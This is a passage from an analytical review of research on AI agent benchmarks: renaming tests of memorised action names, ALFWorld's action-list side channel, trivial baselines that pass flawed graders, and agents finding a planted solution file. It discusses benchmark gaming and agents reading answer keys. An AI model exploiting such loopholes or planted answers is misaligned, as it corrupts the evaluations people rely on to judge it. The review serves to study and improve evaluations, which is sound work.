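| Qwen3-14B | 26.6 | 9.2 | 35% | 79.3 | 73.3 | 93% |

The calculation assumes that renaming would lower the scores of the trained and untrained versions of a model by the same number of points if neither had a habit. This assumption is less reliable when the untrained model scores close to zero, as most of these did in WebShop, because its score can't fall much further. That matters little for Qwen3-8B, whose trained version lost only 3.8 points in WebShop, whatever the cause. It matters more for Gemma 3 4B, whose untrained version fell from 28.3 to 13.8,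 about half its score, so untrained models were not always stable either. One of the three GPT models in the comparison also fell from 21.9 to about 7.

The share of the gain that survives renaming is meaningless where training barely helped. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's TextCraft score by 2 points with the original names and by 6 with new ones, which would be a surviving share of 300%. In Wordle, fine-tuning cut the same model's score from 88% to 20% even with the original names. Wordle had only 25 tasks, but that drop is far too large to be noise, and an average over all ten environments would hide it.

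I also wouldn't take the missing 61% in SciWorld as evidence that the agent lacked knowledge of science experiments. An agent wastes a turn when it types a command that no longer works, so it might know that it has to heat the beaker and still run out of turns.

### Calling actions that no longer exist

Gu and colleagues counted how often agents used an action name that no longer worked. The table gives the average number of these calls per task in the synonym version, before and after fine-tuning.

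| Model | SciWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.15 → 13.22 | 0.01 → 5.51 | 0.43 → 4.02 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.05 → 8.27 | 0.00 → 1.76 | 0.00 → 1.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01 → 3.69 | 0.00 → 0.83 | 0.00 → 0.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 → 3.90 | 0.02 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

Before fine-tuning, the same models almost never used the old action names, which nothing in the prompt suggested. After fine-tuning, they used them several times per task in the environment where their performance also fell the most. This comparison, which Fu and colleagues' rewording test lacked, makes the habit explanation much stronger.

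Error messages often didn't help. In one ALFWorld run, an agent that had to examine a CD under a desk lamp typed "go to desk 1". The environment replied that "go to" was invalid and that it should use "navigate to" instead. The agent's next command was "go to drawer 1", although the correct word was in the last message it had received and it didn't need to read or remember a description.

Models sometimes did worse with synonyms than with symbols. In WebShop, Gemma 3 4B scored 50.6 with synonyms and 75.0 with symbols, and its dead calls fell from 4.02 per task to 0.09. AgentLM-70B also scored higher with symbols in Database. Perhaps a prompt full of ordinary verbs is similar enough to the training prompt to trigger the old response, while a prompt full of symbols isn't. The pattern didn't hold in SciWorld, where all four fine-tuned models did worse with symbols.

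Models can also form such habits before they are fine-tuned on recorded solutions. In SQLGym, where agents write database queries, PIPE renames the label that opens a block of SQL code. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B used the old label 6.91 times per task in the synonym version, and fine-tuning reduced this to 0.41. Models already have the habit of using the old label because they see it constantly in ordinary code. "Untrained" in these comparisons means only that a model was not fine-tuned on agent recordings.

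### Measuring preference when both names work

PIPE takes the old names away. To measure how strongly an agent prefers them, Gu and colleagues also built environments in which the original name and its synonym both work and the prompt lists both. They then count how often the agent uses each. Their measure is called Interface Reliance, or IR:

IR = exp( (1/K) · Σₖ log[ (n_ori(k) + α) / (n_syn(k) + α) ] )

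K is the number of tasks. For task k, n_ori(k) is the number of calls that use original names and n_syn(k) is the number that use synonyms. The constant α, normally 1, prevents division by zero when an agent never uses one of the two kinds of name. Averaging the logarithms and then applying exp gives a geometric mean, so one extreme task can't dominate the result. An IR of 1 means the agent has no overall preference, and a value above 1 means it favours the original names.

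Suppose an agent attempts three tasks:

| Task | Original-name calls | Synonym calls | Ratio with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 10 / 1 = 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 / 5 = 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 / 2 = 0.5 |

IR is the cube root of 10 × 1 × 0.5, or about 1.7. An ordinary average of the three ratios would be 3.8, mostly because of task A. Gu and colleagues avoided an ordinary average because agents tend to stick with whichever name they use first, which produces huge ratios on long tasks.

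Agents may also favour whatever the prompt lists first, so Gu and colleagues run every task twice, once with the original names first and once with the synonyms first. According to their main text, they average the counts from the two runs before computing IR, but according to their appendix, they average the logarithms instead. If an agent made 9 original and 0 synonym calls in one run and 4 of each in the other, averaging the counts would give 2.5 and averaging the logarithms would give about 3.2. The difference is too small to affect the main findings.

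| IR in each environment | AgentLM-13B | AgentLM-70B | Qwen3-14B, untrained | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 15.50 | 9.91 | 1.23 | 0.96 |
| Operating system | 1.38 | 3.90 | 0.95 | 2.72 |
| Database | 1.23 | 2.20 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Knowledge graph | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| WebShop | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.99 |

AgentLM-13B's IR of 15.5 in ALFWorld, calculated with α = 1, is the highest in either benchmark, but the value depends heavily on α. It is 29.8 with α = 0.5 and 8.3 with α = 2, so 15.5 does not mean that the agent used the original labels 15 times as often. All three values fit an agent that uses the original labels about 14 or 15 times per task and never uses the new ones, because the ratio is then (14.5 + α) / α. The preference was therefore close to total, and the 15.5 mostly reflects how long the tasks were. In a game that takes four moves, an agent with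 an equally strong preference could score no higher than 5, so it is risky to compare IR between environments.

Not every model starts with an IR of 1, either. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred "bash" to "exec" in the operating system environment, with an IR of 2.72, presumably because "bash" is the more common word for that action. The cleanest comparisons are of the same model before and after fine-tuning. In SciWorld, Gemma 3 4B's IR rose from 0.88 to 7.69 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.53 to 2.65.

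### How can WebShop show no preference and still collapse?

AgentLM-13B has a balanced IR of exactly 1.00 in WebShop, even though its score there collapsed when the actions were renamed. Both results are possible because IR measures which name an agent chooses when the old and new names both work, while PIPE tests whether it can cope when only the new name works.

For example, an agent might search with the new word "query" but choose products with the old word "click". If it does each twice in a task, its ratio is (2 + 1) / (2 + 1) = 1. If only the new names are available, its searches still work but every click fails, so it can't buy anything. IR pools all the actions in an environment, so it can't reveal this pattern.

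A ratio of 1 could also mean that the agent made no recognisable calls of either kind, since α / α is 1. Or the agent may have used whichever name came first in the prompt, in which case the two runs would cancel out. That doesn't explain the collapse, because such an agent should cope when the prompt lists only the new names. Separate counts for "search" and "click" would probably show which explanation is right, but Gu and colleagues don't give them.

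In practice, a high IR is a good warning sign and a low one is little reassurance.

### What happens over eight rounds of training

Developers usually save several versions of a model during fine-tuning and keep the one with the best benchmark score. Gu and colleagues tested whether this practice favours agents that rely on shortcuts. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Zeng and colleagues' recordings for eight epochs (complete passes through the data) and tested it after each epoch in Database and the operating system environment.

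Early in training, the original score in Database rose while the scores with renamed actions fell and IR increased. A developer who looked only at the original score would have seen steady progress. With more training, the scores with renamed actions recovered, the gap narrowed and IR fell slightly. The model seems to learn the habit first and some of the more general skill later, at least in this environment.

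The recovery was weaker in the operating system environment and appeared mainly with symbols. Gu and colleagues take this to mean that shortcuts are harder to overcome when names have no meaning. I think their result suggests the opposite, since the agent recovered mainly when the names were meaningless symbols. In SciWorld, neither Qwen3-8B nor Gemma 3 4B closed the gap in eight epochs, and IR stayed high throughout.

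The paper gives one epoch as the standard length of its fine-tuning, so the agents behind the surviving shares above may still have been in the early phase. If so, longer training might have helped in some environments. The eight-epoch results make that unlikely for SciWorld, where the losses were largest.

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial recovery with a different test. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions about places with a set of simulated tools, then kept a tool's familiar name but changed its description to forbid using it. The familiar name thus became a misleading cue, whereas PIPE removes familiar cues. The changed description lowered accuracy by 67.7 points after 200 training steps and by 50.4 after 800. It lowered accuracy by 29.8 points even before fine-tuning, so a good part of the problem did not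 come from fine-tuning.

### Does the number of action names explain the difference?

Gu and colleagues propose that agents learn what actions mean when they have few names to learn and plenty of examples, and fall back on surface patterns when they must learn many names from limited data. This explanation fits AgentGym's SciWorld, which has 26 action names, and WebShop, which has two, well. Multiplying the number of recordings by their average length and dividing by the number of action names gives about 1,600 turns per name in SciWorld and 9,900 in WebShop.

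Other environments fit this theory badly. Weather, in which agents look up forecasts and past temperatures, should be the worst case because it has 19 names and only about 90 recorded turns for each. But the four fine-tuned models typed almost no dead names there, and Qwen3-8B scored 40% with the original names, 45% with synonyms and 40% with symbols. The scores mean little because there are only 20 Weather tasks, but the near absence of dead names is informative.

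The AgentBench results seem to fit the theory less well. The benchmark's version of ALFWorld has two action names, with about 4,500 turns for each, and it produced the highest IR of all. The knowledge graph environment has seven action names, with about 560 turns for each, and its IR stayed close to 1.

Perhaps the kind of name matters more than the number. Weather's tools have long, specific names such as "get_historical_temp", which an agent more or less has to copy from the list in its prompt. The labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" appear in every turn of a recording, and an agent never needs to look them up. This difference would explain both exceptions, but no one has tested it by varying only the names.

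### Changing the training instead of the test

PIPE compares agents with different training, but Gu and colleagues never train the same model on the same tasks with and without varied names. Their study therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning produces the habit, but not whether a different training design would prevent it. Two papers published later in 2026 come closer to answering that question.

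Tajdini and colleagues started from AgentLM-7B, the agent that had collapsed in WebShop. They used the released model, with its original action names, as the teacher. The student was a copy of it that saw the same situations with neutral names such as "function_01", and it learned to choose the same actions as the teacher. They also showed the student each situation under a second set of neutral names and penalised it for treating equivalent actions differently. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

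D(p‖q) = Σₐ p(a) · log[ p(a) / q(a) ]

Here p(a) is the probability of choosing action a under one set of names, and q(a) is the probability of choosing the matching action under the other. The divergence is zero when the agent's choices don't depend on the names.

After this training, the agent scored 76.0 with "find" and "press", compared with 5.5 before. So the lost ability was recoverable, and the released model must already have had most of the skills needed to shop. No comparison model received the same amount of extra training without the second set of names, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the training caused the improvement. The agent also still relied too much on names. When each of the two actions had a name that suggested the other, it scored zero, as did the released model.

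Lv and colleagues made this missing comparison by fine-tuning the same base model on either ordinary recordings or a mixture in which 30% of the recordings had altered names, unexpected error messages or unsolvable tasks. After 800 training steps, the forbidden-tool test lowered the ordinary agent's score by 50.4 points and the full-mixture agent's by 4.1. Training with only the altered names and descriptions reduced the drop to 14.9 points. In another test, the agent received an error message with an instruction to switch to a different tool, much like the "use press instead" message in WebShop. The ordinary agent's score fell by 45.3 points and the full-mixture agent's by 5.3.

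They also trained the base model by reinforcement learning. That agent was better at ignoring misleading names, and it usually switched tools when the environment returned an instruction to do so. The agent trained on recordings often treated the error message as a success and invented a result. This is plausibly because the teacher's action always works in clean recordings, so a student can do well in training without reading the environment's reply.

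I find this fairly convincing evidence that how the training data was designed causes much of the problem, and that it is fixable. But the tasks were simple and synthetic, and the model had only 7 billion parameters.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

The largest drops in PIPE come from agents built on Llama 2, a 2023 model. The 2025 Qwen3 and Gemma 3 agents lost much less in WebShop, but they also had more than ten times as many WebShop recordings (3,930 against 351), so we can't attribute the smaller losses to the newer base models alone. None of the fine-tuned agents is close to the best models of late 2026.

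There is some evidence that newer models read more carefully. In another of Tajdini and colleagues' experiments, either of two tools with the same function could meet a request. The more expensive or slower tool had the familiar name, and the request specified the cheap or fast option. Qwen2.5-3B, after reinforcement learning on tool use, answered 73.3% of the original questions correctly and 29.3% of the modified ones. Replacing all the names with neutral ones raised the second score to 46.0%, so the familiar name caused some of the errors. The newer Qwen3.5-4B, trained the same way, scored 84.8% on both sets. Its score fell to 60.2% when the request asked only for a description of the tools and didn't mention cost or speed.

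*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested a recent model, Hunyuan-3-High, with 67 changes to its tools. Replacing a tool's description lowered the score most, while adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered it by only about five points. A new description would have little effect on an agent that relied on memorised names, so this model evidently did read the descriptions, which is the desired behaviour in PIPE. An audit that changed only the names would therefore miss this model's main weakness.

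## A script that solves ALFWorld while observing almost nothing

Renaming a game's actions can expose memorised commands, but a memorised search routine works just as well under any names. In November 2026, Chen and Chen tested such a routine in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. Their script, Patrol, contains no language model and checks one fact at each place it visits. It won all 134 games in the test set of new rooms. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld won 90.3% of them, even though it can read hidden game state.

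A high score in ALFWorld therefore doesn't show that an agent pays attention to its surroundings. Chen and Chen built a set of tests called LOOKOUT to find out what trained agents pay attention to.

### How Patrol works

Patrol starts with a table of where each kind of object lay in the training games. It uses the table to rank the furniture in a new room, then visits each piece in that order, opens it if it is closed, and checks for the object it needs. Once it finds the object, it runs a fixed template for that type of task. For a cleaning task, it takes the object, cleans it at the sink and puts it in its destination.

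In one game, the goal was to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Patrol went to cabinet 6, then 5, then 4, where it found a bowl. It ran the cleaning template and finished in ten steps, within the limit of 50. Patrol averaged 9.7 steps in the new rooms.

Patrol also won 138 of the 140 games in familiar rooms. In one of its two losses, a ladle lay on a dining table that ranked behind 27 cabinets. In the other, the remaining CDs were on a desk that shared a location with the drawer where Patrol already was. The command "go to desk 1" returned "Nothing happens", and Patrol never inspected the desk.

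The script needs little observation, but it relies on a lot of knowledge. Chen and Chen used their understanding of the rules to write its templates, and they took the likely object locations from the training games. It's unclear how much the locations matter, because they don't report a version that searches in random order. The script needs fewer than 10 of the 50 available steps on average, so a worse search order might still win most games.

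### The list of permitted actions

Even the one fact that Patrol checks is available without reading the description of the room. At every step, the agents that Chen and Chen tested receive a description of what is in front of them and a list of the commands the game will accept. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the agent is at cabinet 4 and the bowl is there. The list is therefore a side channel, an input that reveals the answer to a task meant to be solved from another input.

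A second version of Patrol read only the list, not the descriptions. It also won every game in the new rooms, and 97.1% in the familiar ones. Chen and Chen then added decoys, so that the list at every piece of furniture included a "take" command for each object of the right kind. With the decoys, the list-reading version won only 18.7% of games in the new rooms, while the version that read the descriptions still won 100%.

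Researchers still train agents with this list. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), for example, includes it in the prompt at every step. The visual version of ALFWorld had a similar side channel, a text description supplied with each image. *GTR* (2025) and *GTR-Turbo* (2025) removed the text so that agents would have to use the image.

The action list also supplies the exact wording of commands, so deleting it is a poor test of whether an agent observes the room. None of the six agents in Chen and Chen's study won a game without the list. One kept typing "coffee table 1" when the game's name for the object was "coffeetable 1". In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) found the same dependence in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any training on the game. Removing the list cut its success rate from 11.5% to 0.02%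 and raised the share of steps on which the game carried out no action from 63% to 98%.

### The three parts of LOOKOUT

LOOKOUT's scripted references, the versions of Patrol, show how little observation a test requires. If Patrol passes a test, an agent's passing it can't establish that the agent observes more than Patrol does.

The single-step edits measure which input an agent uses. Chen and Chen saved 1,376 situations from games that the expert program had won, then altered them in ways that change the correct next action:

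| Original situation | Edit | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The object isn't here | Add the object | Take it |
| The object is here | Remove the object | Keep searching |
| The last action worked | Replace the reply with "Nothing happens" | Try the action again |
| The container is closed | Show it as open and empty | Move on without opening it |

They made each edit in the description alone, in the action list alone, or in both, which gave 6,494 prompts, including controls. Each agent answered every prompt eight times. Responsiveness measures how much an edit moves the agent towards the correct response:

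R = σ · [ π(A | edited input) − π(A | original input) ]

Here A is the action whose correctness changes, and π is the probability that the agent chooses it. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if less likely. Suppose an agent never tries to take a bowl from an empty countertop, but tries to take one in six of eight answers after the edit adds a bowl to the description. Then R = 6/8 − 0/8 = 0.75. An agent that ignores the edit scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1.

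If an agent relies on one input, either the description or the list, editing that input alone should change its behavior about as much as editing both.

The third part uses whole games, because a reaction at one step may not affect the final result. In some games, Chen and Chen emptied every description, added decoys to the list, or did both. In others, each attempt to manipulate an object had a 30% chance of failing, or the task came with a hint, either true or false, about where the object was.

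### How the trained agents performed

The strongest agent they tested was GiGPO-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Feng, Xue and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025). Their method, GiGPO, has the model attempt the same task eight times from the same starting point and compares each result with the group's average. If six attempts succeed, the average is 0.75, so each success gets an advantage of +0.25 and each failure −0.75 (in the version that doesn't rescale these differences). It also compares the actions the model took in the same situation across different attempts, and adds the two measures together. Training then makes actions with a high total more likely.

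Training raised the 7B model's success rate in ALFWorld from 14.8% to 90.8%, averaged over three runs. The reward depends only on winning, so it doesn't encourage the model to use the description rather than the list.

The table gives the percentage of the 134 new-room games that each agent won. PPO and GRPO are two other reinforcement learning methods.

| Agent | Normal | No descriptions | Decoy list | Both | Failing actions | True hint | False hint |
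|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 18.7 | 9.7 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 10.4 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
| GiGPO-7B | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 | 87.3 | 99.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| PPO-1.5B | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 | 41.8 | 73.9 | 34.3 |
| GRPO-1.5B | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 | 52.2 | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| GiGPO-1.5B | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 | 67.2 | 91.8 | 61.9 |

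GiGPO-7B won about three-quarters of the games without any description of the room. It also did well when it had descriptions but the list was misleading, and its score collapsed only when both inputs were degraded. It seems able to use either one when the other is missing or misleading.

The single-step edits support this. GiGPO-7B's average responsiveness was 0.50 to edits of the description, 0.25 to edits of the list and 0.69 to edits of both. The agent uses both inputs but relies more on the description. As a control, Chen and Chen added an irrelevant object or changed the order of the listed objects. These edits changed the agent's choices about as much as asking the same question again.

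GiGPO-1.5B showed the opposite pattern, with 0.24 for the description and 0.44 for the list. Model size may not explain the difference, because the 1.5B and 7B agents came from different public releases and Chen and Chen tested only one trained 7B agent.

GRPO-1.5B's results are harder to interpret. It responded about equally to the description (0.31) and the list (0.34), yet it lost more than two-thirds of its wins when the descriptions were removed. Perhaps it needs the descriptions to keep track of what its actions have done, since it was also the only agent that reacted much to reports of failure.

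### Failed actions and false hints

When Chen and Chen replaced the reply to a successful action with "Nothing happens", GiGPO-7B mostly carried on as if the action had worked. Its responsiveness was 0.03, even when they also edited the list. The other agents also scored below 0.1, except GRPO-1.5B, which scored 0.30.

The edited lists may have made these scores too low. According to the paper's appendix, each edit adds or removes only the relevant "take" command. If that also applies here, a list could still include a command to put down a bowl that the agent had supposedly failed to pick up. That would give the agent a reason to disbelieve the message.

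Whole games don't have this problem, because the failures in them are real. GiGPO-7B immediately repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases. It still won 87.3% of these games, taking 7.4 extra steps per game, because the failure became apparent later. For example, if the agent fails to pick up a bowl, the command to clean it won't be available at the sink.

Patrol did much worse, winning 33.6% of these games. A cleaning task needs three manipulations (take, clean and put), and the chance that all three work is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. When Chen and Chen added a rule to repeat any action that returned "Nothing happens", Patrol won every game again. GiGPO-7B's recovery shows that it isn't just running a fixed routine like Patrol's, even though it responds slowly to failures.

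The false hints revealed a more serious weakness. In every new-room game, GiGPO-7B went first to the place named in the hint, which is sensible. A competent agent would find nothing there and keep searching, losing only a few steps. But GiGPO-7B's win rate was 26.9 percentage points lower than without a hint. The size of the effect varies a lot, as GiGPO-1.5B's win rate fell by 17.2 points in new rooms but only 2.8 in familiar ones.

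### Scrambled text in earlier games

Researchers had seen a similar problem before language models were commonly used as agents. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, trained a small neural network on 12 text adventure games. They then trained another version in which a fixed random code replaced each observation and command, so "open trap" might become 0x16bb and a similar command would get an unrelated code.

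A person would find such a game almost unplayable, but the network scored slightly higher than the version that received normal text, averaging 25% of the maximum compared with 21%. It scored lower in only one game, Zork I. In Pentari, its score almost doubled, from 26.5 to 51.9.

The codes removed the meaning of the text but still let the network recognise situations it had seen before. Because training and testing used the same game, the network could memorise which command had worked in each situation. When the researchers instead reduced the observation to the name of the current location, the average fell to 12%. So the network didn't need to understand situations, as long as it could tell them apart.

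Yao and colleagues also gave the network a list of valid commands, and they recognised that this list reveals information about the game. If "unlock box" is on the list, there must be a locked box nearby. They recommended testing agents on unseen games and having agents write their own commands. Testing in new rooms, as ALFWorld does, partly follows the first recommendation, but providing an action list goes against the second.

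The scrambled network and Patrol show what a benchmark requires, but not how an ordinary agent gets its score. Chen and Chen investigate this by editing the inputs of trained agents.

### Why benchmarks need trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is an agent so simple that it shouldn't be able to do the task, such as one that does nothing or acts at random. If it scores well, something is wrong with the benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a trivial baseline scored well on τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests under a company's written rules.

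Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as refunding a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket, read the rules and refuse. The benchmark counts the task as solved if the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing also passes. Such an agent scored 6% on the retail tasks and 38% on the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. An agent that output the whole database scored 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the retail tasks, because some tasks only check whether the answer contains specific text.

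The score alone can't distinguish a correct refusal from no response, so this result doesn't mean that the GPT-4o agent was worse at customer service than a program that does nothing. The agent may have earned many of its points on tasks that required real work.

Patrol is a different kind of baseline because it really does put a clean bowl in the cabinet, so ALFWorld is right to count its games as wins. But winning doesn't require close observation. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of task validity, which requires that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, rather than of outcome validity, which requires that the grader accept only real successes.

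Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers both requirements and how developers report results. Developers who follow it should publish the scores of trivial agents and, ideally, provide an automatic solver to show that the tasks are possible. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven had flaws in their grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

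A script can also show that high scores come from the harness rather than the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own ComtradeBench, where agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two leading models scored 97.5, and a script without a language model scored 96.8. The harness handled errors, removed duplicates and submitted the results, while the grader checked the form of the records but not their accuracy. When the researchers gave the harness's jobs to the models and graded the records against the correct ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

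Training experiments can use trivial baselines too. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict what ALFWorld would return after each action, but in one version a coin flip decided the reward. The model's success rate still rose from 11.5% to 30.4%, compared with 37.3% when the reward depended on accurate predictions. Almost three-quarters of the improvement therefore didn't require an informative reward. The agent trained with random rewards got stuck in loops much less often and issued fewer failed commands, which probably explains much of its gain.

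Some newer benchmarks include these checks from the start. *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through behavioural experiments, tightened or replaced scoring rules that a program pressing random keys passed too easily. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, required its scores to rank several scripted policies in the right order before it was used to test any model.

### Objections to LOOKOUT

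Using the action list is legitimate, since Feng and colleagues trained their agents with it and real software often shows users which actions are available. If an agent will always have such a list, relying on it may be harmless, as Chen and Chen acknowledge. This defense is weaker when researchers treat ALFWorld as evidence about robots or other agents that must find out for themselves what is possible. *A Minimal Approach for Natural Language Action Space in Text-based Games* (2023) notes that one way to build such a list is to simulate thousands of actions at every step. This can take too much computation, and trying wrong actions on a real robot can be dangerous.

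A stronger objection is that the altered games were unlike anything in the agents' training. A command on the list normally works, so the agents had little reason to learn what to do when one fails. They had also never seen decoys or hints. A low score may therefore reflect a lack of practice. Chen and Chen propose training a control agent on altered games to test this.

The 23.9% score with no descriptions and a decoy list is especially hard to interpret because Chen and Chen didn't run a script under these conditions to show how well a competent agent would do. An agent could probably still win by trying to take the object at every stop and checking whether the list then includes a command to put it down. The scores with only one altered input are easier to interpret, because a version of Patrol won every new-room game using just the other input.

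The study was also small, covering six open models with at most 7 billion parameters. Each model played each game once, always choosing its most likely next word. With 134 games, the standard error of the difference between GiGPO-7B's normal and decoy scores is about 4 points. The drop of 8.2 points is only about twice the standard error, although a similar drop in familiar rooms makes chance a less likely explanation. Chen and Chen didn't test any of the leading models of late 2026, or agents fine-tuned on recorded solutions, such as those whose scores fell so much when Fu and colleagues reworded the game.

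## Planted solutions and corrupted instructions

The agents in Chen and Chen's study often continued with a plan after a failed action or a false hint. Two studies from 2026 tested for similar behavior with larger changes. One placed the answer to a task in the environment, and the other corrupted or replaced the instructions.

A stable score is a good sign in a renaming audit, because the correct action stays the same under a new name. These two studies changed what the agent should do, so it is a warning sign if the agent behaves as it did before. This inference holds only if the change requires a different action, which is hard to guarantee.

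### Leaving the answer in plain sight

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put a complete solution to each task where the agent would probably come across it, a method they call solution injection. In Terminal-Bench (tasks on a Linux command line) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday chores through the commands of simulated apps, the researchers added a command called "solution", whose help text said it "returns the complete solution to this task".

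An agent "saw" the solution if a command's output showed it, and "used" it if the agent then issued a command that named it, for example to read or run the file. The table gives percentages of runs. The researchers fine-tuned the model Command A on recorded solutions to tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | Agent | Saw it | Used it | Used it, if seen | Success, original | Success, with solution |
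|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 46 | 44.5 | 55.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 63 | 44.6 | 62.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command A | 79.7 | 50.3 | 63 | 28.0 | 45.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 98.2 | 17.4 | 18 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 11 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Command A | 93.9 | 14.8 | 16 | – | 42.2 |
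| AppWorld | gpt-oss-120b | 97.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 40.5 | 43.1 |
| AppWorld | GLM-4.7 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 63.3 | 62.3 |
| AppWorld | Command A | 90.8 | 6.3 | 7 | 34.7 | 34.5 |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that, in most runs, agents ignore the solutions they discover. This is clearly true of AppWorld and SWE-bench, but in Terminal-Bench two of the three agents used the solution in about 63% of the runs in which they saw it.

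In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b had to message any of its user's roommates and friends who had no Venmo account. It asked for the list of commands and repeated the whole list in its reasoning, including "solution", but never called that command. Instead, it opened the phone app's help page and looked up how to search contacts and log in.

Each agent attempted each task ten times, which shows whether the same agent sometimes uses a solution and sometimes doesn't. If c of n attempts used it, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts does so is

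interaction@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 uses in 10 attempts, the estimate is 0.20 for one attempt and 0.78 for five. Over ten attempts, gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once on 82.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 67.4% of SWE-bench tasks, but on only 5.3% of AppWorld tasks. So in the first two benchmarks the agent was inconsistent rather than blind to the file.

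### Tools, prompts and training data

On SWE-bench, Engländer and colleagues gave agents a command line, either alone or with a dedicated file editor. Agents with the editor used the planted solution less often in all four comparisons (two models in two harnesses). The smallest drop was from 21.5% to 19.0%, and the largest was from 16.0% to 8.4%. But the editor also raised success on the original benchmark, in one case from 5.8% to 50.8%. This contradicts the paper's general claim that the configurations with the most curiosity also perform best.

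The prompt affected both how often gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution and how many of the original tasks it solved. With the plainest prompt, it used the solution in 23.1% of Terminal-Bench runs and solved 40.0% of the original tasks. Advising it to explore first raised use to 29.3%. Telling it to investigate every file it discovered raised use to 37.1%, and it solved 44.5% of the original tasks. More reasoning also increased use of the solution, which was only 11.1% at the model's lowest reasoning setting.

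The Terminal-Bench figures in the table come from the strictest prompt, so an agent that didn't open solution.sh was also disobeying an instruction. The SWE-bench prompt lists five steps, from reading the relevant code to checking edge cases, and none of them is to look through the directory. The prompts may therefore explain some of the difference between the two benchmarks.

The evidence on training data is weaker. In AppWorld, a version of Command A trained on AppWorld's own tasks used the solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the version trained on broader command-line tasks. Engländer and colleagues take this as a sign that narrow training suppresses curiosity. In SWE-bench, though, the version trained on software repairs used the solution more often than the broader one (21.5% against 14.8%). The paper gives no rate for the model before fine-tuning, so the comparison can't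 show that training lowered the rate.

How they chose recordings may matter more. For each training task, they collected five attempts by gpt-oss-120b and kept only the shortest successful one, which tends to discard attempts where the agent explored first. They also tried three kinds of training meant to make agents notice the unexpected, such as removing files partway through a task and restoring them later, but none increased use of the planted solution.

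### Did the agents distrust the file?

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents that found the solution but didn't use it had suspected a trap. They had GLM-4.7 read what these agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery, and it found no case of suspicion. In Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 50.0% of these runs and mentioned it without following up in another 44.6%.

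An agent's silence about something is weak evidence that it was not a factor, since GPT-6.1 Sol seldom mentioned the room patterns it relied on. Renaming the file gives stronger evidence. When the researchers called it README.md, a file that agents routinely open, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as when it was called solution.sh. Distrust of the word "solution" therefore can't explain why the agent left the file unused in the other runs.

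When prompted to run the file, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95.0% of runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks, so inability does not explain why it often left the file unused without that instruction. Asking the model, when it found the file, whether anything it had observed might be relevant was enough to raise use from 37.1% to 53.3%.

Agents may still have learned to silently leave answer keys alone or avoid acting on text they find in files, and none of these controls addresses that possibility. A better test would plant something the agent needs but that isn't the answer.

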